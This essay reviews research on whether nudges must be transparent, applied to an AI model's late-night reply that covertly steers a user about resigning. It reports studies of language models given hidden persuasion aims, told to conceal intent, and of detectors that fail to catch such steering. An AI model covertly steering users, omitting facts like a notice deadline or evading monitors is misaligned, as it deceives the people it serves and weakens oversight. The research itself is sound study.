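Bovens wants nudges to be visible so that citizens can catch a government that goes too far. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, examine what that would require of citizens. Accepting only nudges that the "average Joe" can spot without special effort would rule out many useful ones. Training everyone to spot every nudge would take a huge effort and might not work, since psychologists have found that framing affects even careful thinkers. It would also defeat one purpose of nudges, which is to save people's limited attention for choices they care about more. Relying on expert whistleblowers to spot nudges would give everyone else too little control.

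Ivanković and Engelen propose that people should be able to stay inattentive most of the time and become watchful when a nudge steers them toward something they do not want. This requires basic public education about biases, a public register of the government's nudges, democratic debate about their aims, and enough experts to warn the public. They argue that in such a society in-principle token transparency comes close to type transparency, because people who know in general what the government is doing can discover the rest when they need to.

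The register works less well for chat. Ivanković and Engelen say that the nudges in it must take fairly stable forms, or people will not recognise them. A developer could register its late-night rule, but not the sentences the model will write under it. Experts can inspect a cafeteria's shelves, but they cannot normally read a stranger's conversation. Ivanković and Engelen also set a higher standard for weighty decisions, such as buying a house or choosing an education. For these, they think it is not enough that people see the nudge after it has worked, even if it works on them only once. Resigning from a job is surely a weighty decision too.

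They build partly on *The Power to Nudge*, in which the political philosopher Andreas Schmidt asks that a watchful person be able to detect a nudge and understand the intention behind it "with not unreasonable effort". He values transparency as a check on power, because when a government nudges people openly and democratically, they gain some control over the environments in which they choose. By that reasoning, a user who easily ignores the assistant's advice could still object to having no say in the rule behind it.

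Another common argument is that people can easily resist a nudge only if they can easily become aware of it, so if a nudge must be easy to resist to be permissible, it must also be transparent. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, deny that resisting depends on awareness. In their example, the head of a company has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level so that his staff will buy them. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for something healthier and takes that. He doesn't know that the placement could influence him or that anyone intended it to. De Marco and Douglas say that he easily resisted the nudge.

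De Marco and Douglas introduce Liliana, who is on a diet, to address the possible objection that the nudge never affected Jacob, so he had nothing to resist. Liliana knows no more about Giovanni than Jacob does. The placement does tempt her, but she reminds herself of her plan and leaves the snack behind.

De Marco and Douglas hold that people resist a nudge whenever they intentionally act contrary to what it is meant to make them do, even if they don't know about it. One could object that Liliana may resist only the temptation, since nobody can intend to defy a nudge they don't know about. De Marco and Douglas reply that this makes resistance too narrow to matter morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and a customer who barely feels the pull takes the unhealthy snack she already wanted. If resisting required an intention to defy the nudge, her not knowing about it would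 be enough for a strong objection to it, which they find hard to believe.

They add that transparency can make a nudge harder to resist. An employer might enrol its staff in a pension scheme by default and tell them it did so to increase their savings. Some employees would take this as expert advice and find it harder to opt out.

De Marco and Douglas's argument works well for the user who decided in March. That user can send the email at once, whether or not they notice that the reply favours waiting. But Jacob and Liliana, like that user, had settled plans. Someone still unsure about resigning has none, and may need to notice the flattering phrase before they can discount it. Awareness can also matter to someone who could easily resist. A user who misses a notice deadline could have sent the email at any time, but did not know there was a reason to hurry.

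De Marco and Douglas consider only single nudges aimed at single people, and they set aside the other reasons for transparency, such as holding nudgers accountable. Their conclusion is so limited that it is compatible with Schmidt's concern about power. Even though Jacob got the lunch he wanted, he cannot complain about Giovanni's scheme if he never learns of it.

### Testing the 2 a.m. reply

The developer told nobody about the late-night rule, so the reply has no type transparency. The table applies the other tests to each move, except the requirement to identify the architect, which every move fails. The second column uses Bovens's watchful-person test, and the last two use Hansen and Jespersen's original test and their four kinds of nudge.

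| Move in the reply | Could a watchful user unmask it? | Could this user be expected to see the aim and the means? | Kind of nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the user must be tired | Yes | Probably, since it is an open argument for waiting | Transparent type 2 |
| Listing "send it in the morning" first | Probably | Unclear: the advice is plain, but the effect of its position may not be | Type 2, transparency unclear |
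| Calling the present job "keeping your options open" | With difficulty, by thinking of a less flattering description | No | Non-transparent type 2 |
| Asking whom the user has talked to | Perhaps | Unclear: the question may express interest, prompt reflection or cause delay | Type 2, transparency unclear |
| Leaving out the notice deadline | Only by checking the notice period elsewhere | No | Non-transparent type 2 |

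The omitted deadline comes closest to a subliminal image, because even a watchful user would find nothing in the reply to notice. Unlike someone shown a subliminal image, the user could still ask the assistant whether there is any reason not to wait. That helps only if the user thinks to ask and the assistant answers honestly.

Under Hansen and Jespersen's rule for non-transparent type 2 nudges, the developer would need the user's consent each time the assistant used the nudge. It is impractical for an assistant to ask at 2 a.m. for permission to describe the present job in flattering terms, so the developer should drop the phrase and have the assistant mention the deadline. A pop-up break reminder avoids these problems because it obviously comes from the product and openly suggests a break.

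The tests give no clear answer about the order of the list or the closing question, mainly because the model wrote the reply for one person. A diner can compare today's cafeteria with yesterday's, or with the one across the road, but the user has no standard version of the reply to compare with. "Send it in the morning" may come first because of the developer's rule, or because the user mentioned an hour earlier that their manager is bad-tempered at night. De Marco and Douglas distinguish what is in front of a person, what effect it tends to have, and whether somebody arranged it for that effect. They suspect that even people who understand the effect often cannot tell whether anyone intended it. The user can see which option comes first and may know that first options have an advantage, but cannot read the system prompt to find out whether anybody planned the order.

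It is also hard to say what this user could "reasonably be expected" to see. For a cafeteria, a researcher could ask a hundred diners whether they noticed the arrangement and what they thought it was for. The 2 a.m. reply had one reader, who was tired and three hours into the conversation. Showing it to a hundred rested strangers would reveal little about what that reader could have noticed. A developer could instead ask many users who received late-night replies what they noticed. The developer would learn how often users recognize the rule behind such replies, but not whether this reply was transparent.

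Bovens's protection for minorities is also weaker in chat. A watchful diner who works out why the fruit is at the front can warn everyone in the queue, because they all face the same shelf. But nobody else will receive the 2 a.m. reply, so a user who spots the nudge in it would have to publish the reply to warn others, and hope that they recognised the same pattern in their own conversations. Many users noticed that Claude kept telling them to go to bed, but they could not agree on whether anyone had intended it.

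## Is steering in a chat harder to notice than steering by an interface?

Whether a nudge passes the tests of Bovens or of Hansen and Jespersen depends largely on whether people can notice it, which researchers can measure by asking them. Experiments only partly support the reasonable expectation that people notice less in a chat than on a page of boxes and buttons. When one team used the same simple nudge on a search page and in a chat, people overlooked it about equally often. Chat differs more clearly in that a model can also steer with its wording, which sways far more people than an item's position does, and most people miss that too.

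"Noticing" can mean seeing a nudge, its effect or the intention behind it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds that a person may notice a cue and still think it harmless. Researchers have asked about different kinds of noticing, so the percentages they report are hard to compare.

### Why chat might hide steering, and why it might not

A web form usually shows the unticked option beside the ticked one, but a chat user has no standard reply to compare with the one they received. Asking for another reply or opening a new chat may not help, because the same system prompt would shape the new reply too.

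Users also have trouble separating the steering from the help they asked for. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that people can scroll past sponsored search results, install ad blockers or learn what a paid placement looks like. In a chat, the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them, so an ad blocker would have no separate ad to remove.

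Shi and colleagues also argue that long conversations and memory let small nudges accumulate. An assistant might call the user's current job "secure" at eleven, ask about the rent at midnight and mention other people's regrets at one. Each remark would look harmless, so the user would have no single reply to object to. Most experiments so far have used one short session, so they can't show how much such accumulation matters.

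On the other hand, a chat leaves the user a record, unlike a supermarket shelf. The user can reread the 2 a.m. reply after a night's sleep and see that everything in it favored the same choice. A friend who sees the conversation might even ask about the notice period. But rereading, like asking the assistant directly, mainly helps someone who already suspects something, and it often happens only after they have decided.

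### How often people notice interface nudges

Most of the evidence on interfaces concerns defaults, such as a preselected option. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the research. In a 2012 study by Dhingra and colleagues, 71% of a student sample noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them, and most of the sample recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two 2023 studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, only about a third of participants noticed that one option had been preselected. The figure rose to almost 60% when a message pointed out the preselection.

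Michaelsen suspects that such experiments exaggerate how much people notice in daily life. Most take place online or in a laboratory, where participants face a single choice and anything odd about it stands out. Someone renewing an insurance policy on the bus pays less attention. He also reports that in several studies only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about a nudge after the researchers had disclosed it.

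Some interface nudges are as plain as a pop-up reminder to take a break, but interfaces can hide steering too. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz on dark patterns, designs that mislead or pressure users, usually for the provider's benefit. Subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and they often went unnoticed. Aggressive ones made users angry and distrustful.

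### The same nudge on a search page and in a chat

Salvi and colleagues compared the two media most directly. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each picked a Kindle title to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and did not tell most participants. On the search page, they moved these books up the list. In one version of the chat, they placed them first in a row of books that users could swipe through, and kept the original descriptions.

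Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books it favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of the named books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who reported no bias. The average score was 2.9% for the search page and 3.6% for the chat, and the difference was not significant.

These scores are lower than the share of participants who suspected bias. Among those who reported it, search users were right about 24.4% of the books they named, and chat users about 37.6%. Dividing the average scores by these figures suggests that about 12% of search users and 10% of chat users reported any bias. Many of them were probably guessing, since one book in five was sponsored and a random pick would be right 20% of the time.

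A nudge that works through the order of items does not seem harder to notice in a chat than on a search page. But this result is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody noticed the placement in either medium, which left little room for a difference to show. The placement also had little effect: 22.4% of the search users and 26.8% of the chat users picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. And the row of books is a small interface inside the chat, so this part of the experiment did not test wording.

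In another version of the chat, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and 61.2% of participants did so. More participants noticed the steering than when the sponsored books merely came first. Bias was reported by 22.3%, who were right about 80.1% of the books they named. That goes against the idea that conversational steering is simply less visible. But the persuasion also worked on far more people, with the share who chose a sponsored book about 41 percentage points above chance. Even if everyone who noticed was among the people it swayed, it would still have swayed about 19 in every 100 participants without their noticing.

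When Salvi and colleagues also told the model to hide its intent, the share who reported bias fell to 14.6% and the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. Concealment thus roughly halved the effect above chance. A developer that wants to hide its steering may therefore have to accept weaker steering. The five models did not differ significantly in any version.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many people minded once they knew. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom the model had tried to persuade, and by 3.2 points in the chat that simply listed sponsored books first. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which may be chance.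 Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, but the book was free, and steering that led someone to miss a notice deadline would be harder to forgive.

### Labels on advertisements in chat

Labeling advertising does not fully solve the problem. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each of these "Sponsored". The group's average detection score was 35.1%, about twice the score without labels. In the same group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without labels.

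Oddly, people who were shown labels scored only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of a labelled product when the survey asked about bias. If so, the question also fails to count people in the other groups who noticed that the chatbot favoured a certain book but took this for ordinary enthusiasm. The detection scores would then understate how many people noticed the favouritism, though not necessarily how many recognised it as steering.

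A smaller study also found that people can see something without understanding its purpose. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot on OpenAI's models that looked much like ChatGPT and put advertisements in its answers. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and mentioned a product to match. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, with unlabelled ones, or with a notice in the bottom right-hand corner of the screen. Even with the notice, 49.15% of participants did not notice any advertisements. Participants generally noticed the product mentions but didn't necessarily regard them as advertising. Without the notice, they found answers with advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without them. The user at 2 a.m. could likewise see "send it in the morning" without realising that someone else had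 an interest in it.

Tang and colleagues also offer a little support for the idea that users can question a chat. Very few participants clicked on the notice to learn more, but several asked the chatbot about the advertisements, including how it had selected them and who was paying. They found it natural to ask the chatbot because they were already talking to it, which makes it more important that its answers are true.

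### Hidden aims in personal advice

People may behave differently when they ask for advice about their lives. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants invented dilemmas about either money or emotions. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, for instance, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again. One agent was designed only to help. Another had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

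In the emotional dilemmas, about 42% of responses shifted to a harmful option after a talk with either manipulative agent, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the dilemmas about money, about 60% shifted with the manipulative agents. The paper reports the neutral agent's rate for these as 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but the gap is wide either way.

Few participants voiced any suspicion. Sabour and colleagues counted the people who mentioned ulterior motives in their feedback, but did not ask participants whether the agent had any.

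| Agent | Mentioned ulterior motives: money | Mentioned ulterior motives: emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These figures are minimums, since some people may have had doubts without reporting them. Each group also had only about 39 people, so 8.1% is about three people, and the differences in the emotional dilemmas could be due to chance. Still, 86.4% of participants in the emotional dilemmas found the agent with the hidden objective helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral agent.

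Adding the list of tactics to the hidden objective did not increase the number of harmful shifts, but it more than doubled the share of people who voiced suspicion in the dilemmas about money. Participants apparently reacted more to the tactics, which resemble a salesman's tricks, than to the aim. They would have less to react to in an assistant with an ordinary, friendly manner and an undisclosed goal, like the one in the resignation case. Resigning also resembles the emotional dilemmas more than the purchases, and people voiced less suspicion of the manipulative agents in the emotional dilemmas.

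Shi and colleagues tested recognition under much better conditions. They use "LLM dark patterns" to mean manipulative or deceptive ways of interacting that lead people toward beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not anyone designed them. They showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, one for each type of pattern they had identified. Each scenario paired a manipulative reply with a neutral reply to the same request, which gave participants a comparison that chat users normally lack.

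Participants readily spotted replies that claimed a false authority, slipped into sexual role-play, pried into private matters or had an obvious commercial purpose. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as the way chatbots talk, especially when they were concentrating on the task or trusted the AI more than their own judgment. Thirty-four people are too few for reliable percentages, but the pattern is useful because participants had a plain reply for comparison, which made flattery easier to notice. If people overlook it under those conditions, they are unlikely to do better without the comparison. The phrase "keeping your options open" and the kind remark about tiredness both sound like ordinary chatbot politeness.

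Some participants recognised a dark pattern and liked it anyway, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. So when a user doesn't object, the developer cannot tell whether the user didn't notice the steering or welcomed it.

### When the hidden aim is good for the user

In the experiments so far, the hidden aim served an advertiser or harmed the user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) also gave an assistant hidden aims meant to do people good, which comes closest to wellbeing-motivated steering. Their study, known as PUPPET, had 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain, with an average age of 42. About 72% used AI often or daily.

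Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to work more or live better. They filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and circumstances, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes". They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

Shen and colleagues wrote five pairs of hidden aims, on dependence on the assistant, productivity, privacy, spending, and views of the world. For productivity, the model normalised overwork in the harmful version and encouraged rest and self-compassion in the prosocial one. Both versions used the same instructions, which told the model to guide the user secretly and let it use one of three randomly drawn tactics in each message, such as guilt, flattery or an appeal to what everyone else does. Half of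 the participants got replies that drew on their questionnaire answers. Two further groups talked to a neutral assistant that gave balanced pros and cons, again with or without the questionnaire answers.

The table gives the average change in belief for each of the six groups. For the groups with a hidden aim, a positive number means belief moved toward that aim.

| Assistant | Without the user's profile | With the user's profile |
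|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial hidden aim | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| No hidden aim | +3.45 | −0.50 |

The harmful aims moved people by about ten points out of a hundred, while the prosocial aims had no effect distinguishable from zero. Individuals differed a great deal (the standard deviation was above 20 points in every group), and whether the aim was harmful or prosocial accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Shen and colleagues report a combined average of 5.83 for the four groups with a hidden aim. If the groups were of similar size, however, their separate averages would combine to only about 4.2, so it is safer to rely on the figures in the table.

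Giving the model the user's profile made no significant difference. This weakens the worry that an assistant steers mainly by tailoring its message to each person's character, at least in a short conversation. Tailoring could still affect whether people notice the steering, because even without the profile, the model responded to what each person had just written, so no two participants read the same conversation.

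Shen and colleagues think the prosocial aims failed because people already agreed with them or had no strong view, which left little room for change. The aims themselves may also be part of the reason. A model secretly trying to get people to consider several perspectives has nothing definite to push for, unlike one trying to get them to spend money, and if it succeeds, their beliefs may move either way.

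Steering someone for their own good could still be effective under either explanation. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs, whereas the late-night rule is meant to change what the user does. The user at 2 a.m. may already believe that sleep improves decisions, and an assistant could get them to put the email off until morning without changing that belief.

The study also leaves open whether people notice prosocial steering. After the conversation, participants rated how manipulative the assistant had been and whether it was pushing them toward something harmful or beneficial. The published results cover the changes in belief but not these ratings, which would have been useful because the effect could plausibly go either way. People might notice steering less when the advice suits them, since nothing makes them suspicious, or more, because a chatbot that keeps bringing up rest sounds like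 a health campaign.

### Could a detector notice instead?

Software might detect steering that users miss. Shen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o apply four existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception to all 1,035 conversations. They compared each of the nine resulting scores with how much the person's belief had changed in either direction. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, which is practically zero. The ninth score, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137 and so explained about 2% of the variation in belief change.

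Shen and colleagues point out that looking for manipulative language, as these methods do, is different from predicting its effect. A pushy chatbot may convince fewer people than a gentle one. But the result still matters if experts are to monitor conversations on the public's behalf, as Ivanković and Engelen want them to do with government nudges. An auditor who used such a detector to select suspicious chats would be hardly more likely to find the ones that changed people's minds than if they chose at random. Human reviewers may not be reliable either, since the people who labelled manipulative replies for the DISARM study often disagreed.

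Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly how far a person's belief would move. Four models read the conversation and the person's first rating, and their predictions correlated at roughly 0.4 with the real changes. The first rating probably helped, because someone who starts near 0 or 100 can move far only toward the middle. Even so, predicting changes in belief seems a more promising way for software to detect steering than looking for tricks.

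### How far the figures can be compared

The table sets the noticing rates side by side, with what the researchers counted as noticing.

| Steering | Share who noticed | What counted as noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Default in a choice task (Dhingra and colleagues, in Michaelsen) | 71% | Seeing the default |
| Preselected option (van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, in Michaelsen) | About a third; almost 60% once pointed out | Seeing the preselection |
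| Sponsored books high in search results (Salvi and colleagues) | About 12% (calculated) | Reporting any bias |
| Sponsored books first in a chat (Salvi and colleagues) | About 10% (calculated) | Reporting any bias |
| A chatbot that promotes sponsored books (Salvi and colleagues) | 22.3%; 14.6% when it hides its intent | Reporting any bias |
| Advertisements in chatbot answers, with a notice (Tang and colleagues) | About 51% | Noticing any advertisements |
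| An adviser with a hidden objective (Sabour and colleagues) | 8.1% to 28.9% | Mentioning ulterior motives unasked |

The kind of nudge and the question researchers ask seem to affect how many people report steering at least as much as the medium does. The figures for interface nudges range from about 12%, for the placement of books in search results, to 71%, so comparing only the top and bottom rows makes chat look better at hiding steering than the full range suggests. People can more easily say yes to "Was an option already ticked?" than volunteer that an adviser had a secret agenda. A ticked box is also either there or not, whereas a chatbot's enthusiasm for a book is a matter of degree, and a good bookseller would show some too.

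The participants also had different things at stake. Those in the study by Salvi and colleagues received a real book, while those in the study by Sabour and colleagues discussed invented problems. Neither study examined tired users making serious decisions, such as whether to leave a job. Pilli and Nallur found that a demanding conversation makes some nudges more effective. A tired user might also notice less, but Pilli and Nallur did not ask their participants whether they had noticed anything.

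A better experiment would test the same sentence in an interface and in a chat. Some users about to send an important email late at night would see "Many people prefer to send this kind of message in the morning" in a pop-up, and others would see it in the assistant's reply, between the draft and the closing question. All of them would then say whether anything had encouraged them to wait, what it was, and whether they thought someone had put it there on purpose. Salvi and colleagues came close to this for the order of products, but no one has yet made such a comparison for wording, which is how an assistant does most of its steering.

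## Does telling people about an interface nudge cancel its effect?

Telling people about a nudge usually does not cancel its effect. In most experiments, people who had read a notice about a nudge followed it about as often as people who had read nothing. Michaelsen concludes in his review that Bovens's claim about nudges working best in the dark has, in this sense, "been proven wrong". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled results from 23 publications in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* and also found no average loss of effect. But almost all of these experiments tested preselected options (defaults), mostly online and with little at stake, and Michaelsen spends most of his review on reasons for caution. In two of the better-known experiments, the default lost some of its effect when people were told about it, roughly 40% in one and 75% in the other, although neither estimate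 is precise.

### Telling people before they choose

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which patients say what treatment they want if they become too ill to speak. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. The paper reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another. The form covered five life-prolonging measures, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to forms with either the answers favouring comfort or those favouring a longer life already ticked. Anyone who disagreed had to tick another box and initial it.

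Before starting the form, some participants read a notice that described defaults as "decisions that go into effect if people don't take actions to do something different". It also explained that one group would find the comfort answers already ticked and another would find the life-prolonging answers ticked. The remaining participants read the same explanation only after completing the form.

Averaged across the five treatments, 46.9% of people who had no warning chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it was not, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Among people who had read the warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 9.5 points. This smaller average gap was still statistically significant, but dialysis was the only individual treatment with a significant gap. Loewenstein and colleagues write that the warning "weakened but did not wipe out" the default.

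Their notice also told people that another group had the opposite answers preselected, which implied that nobody was recommending either set. That could weaken the default, because people sometimes take a preselected answer as a recommendation. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore regard their study as a hard test of the default. They suspect that more of the effect would have survived if the notice had said that policymakers chose the default deliberately.

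In experiments that Michaelsen reviews, Steffel and colleagues (2016) used defaults to get Americans to share personal data, do extra work for researchers, choose certain foods, or pick environmentally friendly features for a flat. Each comparison of a disclosed with an undisclosed default involved about 100 to 220 people. Disclosure made no significant difference to what people chose, except in one case involving luxury features.

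There is less evidence from shops and canteens. Kroese and colleagues (2016) moved healthier food to a more prominent place at a Dutch railway station, and disclosing the move did not change its effect. *'Fear of the Light'*, an early draft of the meta-analysis by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, lists a sample of only 91 for this experiment. Cheung and colleagues (2019) also found that disclosure made no difference to nudges toward healthier takeaway food, with 589 participants in one comparison and 1,090 in another. Michaelsen points out that the notices in the field studies were short and that hardly anyone objects to healthy snacks.

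Most participants in this research risk a few cents or nothing. In 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested larger stakes with 498 participants in laboratories in Germany and the Netherlands. They set a default that would have people give €8 of a €10 sign-up fee to climate protection. The default still worked when they disclosed it, although their findings were "somewhat inconclusive" for notices saying it might influence behaviour. They found no sign that the result depended on reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom feels restricted.

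Yavor Paunov and his co-authors found that some disclosure notices made more people go along with a default. Paunov's dissertation, *Transparent defaulting*, describes the opposite worry, that people who discover an influence will retaliate by opting out. The researchers tested several notices in small online experiments published between 2019 and 2020, with roughly 100 to 165 people in each comparison. Most of the experiments asked participants to agree to extra work for a research project, and one concerned the choice of university courses.

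The 2020 experiment makes this result less impressive. Paunov and his co-authors gave some people the notice without any default and found that it still changed behaviour, apparently more than the default did. Combining the two had a larger effect than either alone. Michaelsen calls such a combination a "double nudge". He quotes a notice from this literature that told participants that by going along with the default "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". That notice is a plea for help as much as a disclosure, so its success is weak evidence of how people respond when they merely learn that a nudge is present.

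### How much of the effect is left?

A researcher who finds no significant difference between a disclosed and an undisclosed nudge has not shown that the nudge kept its full effect. A more useful measure is the retained share, the part of the effect that survives disclosure:

retained share = (rate with the disclosed nudge − rate without a nudge) ÷ (rate with the undisclosed nudge − rate without a nudge)

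A share of 100% means that disclosure did not change the nudge's effect, and a share of 0% means that disclosure cancelled it. A share above 100% means that disclosure made the nudge stronger, and a negative share means that it made the nudge backfire. Calculating the share requires a group that received no nudge, which many experiments lack.

In *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021) recruited 1,098 people online, showed them a UNICEF advertisement and gave them a 50-cent bonus, which they could keep or donate in whole or in part. For some participants, a full donation was preselected. Others read that about 80% of people donate in similar situations, and others had to say what they thought was the morally right thing to do. Half of each of these three groups also read a notice about the nudge.

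The notice about the default told participants that the preselected choice was to donate and that changing a default "is a method that can be used to affect behavior". It also said that companies and organisations often use this method and that it has a large impact, for example on organ donation and insurance.

Without any nudge, 46.0% of participants donated something. The undisclosed default raised this to 61.7%, an increase of 15.7 points. When the default came with a notice, 50.1% donated, only 4.1 points more than without a nudge. The notice therefore removed about three-quarters of the default's effect.

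That figure is very uncertain, however. Each group had roughly 157 people, so the remaining effect of 4.1 points could plausibly be anything from about −7 to +15. The evidence for the fall is also borderline. Gråd and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. A two-sided test, which also allows for a rise, would give about 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

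The table also includes the message about what other people donate and the advance directives. Loewenstein and colleagues had no group without a default, so the "effect" in their row is the difference between the two opposite defaults.

| Nudge | Effect undisclosed | Effect disclosed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected donation (Gråd and colleagues) | 15.7 points | 4.1 points | 26% |
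| "About 80% donate" (Gråd and colleagues) | 4.0 points | 9.4 points | 235% |
| Preselected treatment answers (Loewenstein and colleagues) | 16.7 points | 9.5 points | 57% |

The 235% in the second row means little because its denominator, the effect of the undisclosed message about other donors, was not statistically significant and may really be zero. A vaccination study by Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, Kantorowicz and Wells (2022) has the same problem. Disclosure made no difference there, but according to Michaelsen the nudges hadn't raised people's intention to get vaccinated in the first place, so there was no effect for disclosure to reduce.

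The other two rows, on advance directives and UNICEF donations, are more informative. The default on the directives lost over two-fifths of its effect when it was disclosed, and the two results could easily come from the same underlying loss. Researchers nevertheless usually cite the directives as evidence that defaults survive disclosure and the donations as the exception.

### Do people resist only the goals they reject?

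Hansen and Jespersen argued that openness weakens a nudge mainly when people do not share its goal. Michaelsen also suspects that much depends on whether the encouraged behaviour fits a person's values and interests, but notes that few experiments have examined this. The exceptions give the idea some support.

In a study by Steffel and colleagues, participants imagined acquiring a flat in which either environmentally friendly or luxury features were the default. Disclosing the nudge reduced the choice of luxury features but not of environmentally friendly ones. Because the method was the same in both cases, participants seem to have reacted to the default's purpose. It is less clear what they objected to. They may have liked the luxury features but distrusted the motive of a seller who would profit from them.

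The advance directives show a similar pattern. More than three-quarters of participants said that, in general, they preferred comfort to a longer life. The warning raised the share who chose comfort by 11.0 percentage points when the life-prolonging answers were pre-ticked, but by only 3.8 points when comfort was. So the default that most people disagreed with lost far more of its influence. The warning may have made people think harder about what they wanted, rather than provoking a protest, because in both groups it also reduced the share who left the decision to a relative or another representative, from about 28% to about 22%.

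In the lottery experiment by Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), which had 748 British participants, a message about other people's choices encouraged participants to pick a high-risk, high-payoff lottery. Fewer people picked it when the researchers disclosed the nudge. Cautious people may have resisted a goal they did not share. But Gråd and colleagues mention that the risky lottery also had the highest expected payoff, so anyone who wanted to maximize their average payoff did share the goal. Alternatively, participants may have taken the message as evidence about which lottery was good, and trusted it less once they knew why it was there.

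The UNICEF donations are the hardest to interpret. More than half of the people who weren't nudged kept all the money, so the default must have worked on some people who would otherwise not have given. They could plausibly have changed their minds when they saw how it worked. But the climate default meant giving up far more, €8 out of €10, and it still worked when disclosed. Gråd and colleagues suggest instead that a default is harder to see through than a moral question, so people learn more from a notice about it. That would explain why disclosure weakened the default and not the other two nudges in their study, but it doesn't explain why so many other defaults still worked when disclosed.

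Gråd and colleagues also asked participants whether the nudge had felt like an attempt to manipulate them. Of those who faced a nudge, 642 said yes and 304 said no. Those who said yes donated about as often as people without a nudge, and only those who said no donated more. This may not show that nudges fail on people who see through them, because the question came after the choice, and someone who has just kept 50 cents that could have gone to children has a reason to call the request manipulative. Reading the notice was practically unrelated to feeling manipulated.

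An average effect near zero may also hide opposite reactions, because a notice can persuade some people and annoy others. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found no negative effect of disclosure on average in an online experiment with a default, but the effect depended on how long people took to decide. In a 2023 version of the paper, with 623 participants, Schütze and colleagues reported that more people kept the default when they knew about it, and that this increase came only from slow deciders. Among the slow deciders, those more prone to reactance left the default more often.

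To test Hansen and Jespersen's idea properly, researchers would have to ask people about their goals well before nudging them, then compare how disclosure affects those who share the nudge's goal and those who do not. If the idea is right, a retained share well below 100% is not always a failure, because some of the lost effect comes from choices people did not want to make.

### Why the null results prove less than they seem to

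The experiments mostly compare people who received a notice with people who did not, but Bovens's claim is about people who know of a nudge and people who do not. These groups differ because many people who receive a notice do not take it in, and many others spot a default that nobody has pointed out.

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues found that about a third of people noticed a default without a notice and almost 60% noticed it with one. Suppose Bovens were completely right and a default had no effect on anyone who noticed it. It would then work on about 67% of people without a notice and about 40% with one, so disclosure would leave it with roughly 60% of its effect (40 ÷ 67). A default worth 15 points would drop to 9. In a study with groups as small as those of Gråd and colleagues, that 6-point difference would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, so the researchers would report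 that disclosure had no significant effect.

Michaelsen cites a few experiments, some of them his own, in which people who were aware of the nudge seem to have behaved much like the other participants. If that finding holds up, Bovens is wrong in the stronger sense as well, but few researchers have checked which participants were aware of the nudge.

The notices differ so much that "disclosure" is hardly a single treatment. One survey of the literature lists nine aspects of a nudge that a notice might reveal, such as its existence, its purpose or the psychology behind it. Michaelsen proposes that a notice intended to prevent manipulation should at least tell people that a nudge is meant to influence them, and toward what. The notices in some well-known experiments fall short of this, so an assistant's developer could not rely on those results to show that a full explanation would not weaken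 the nudge.

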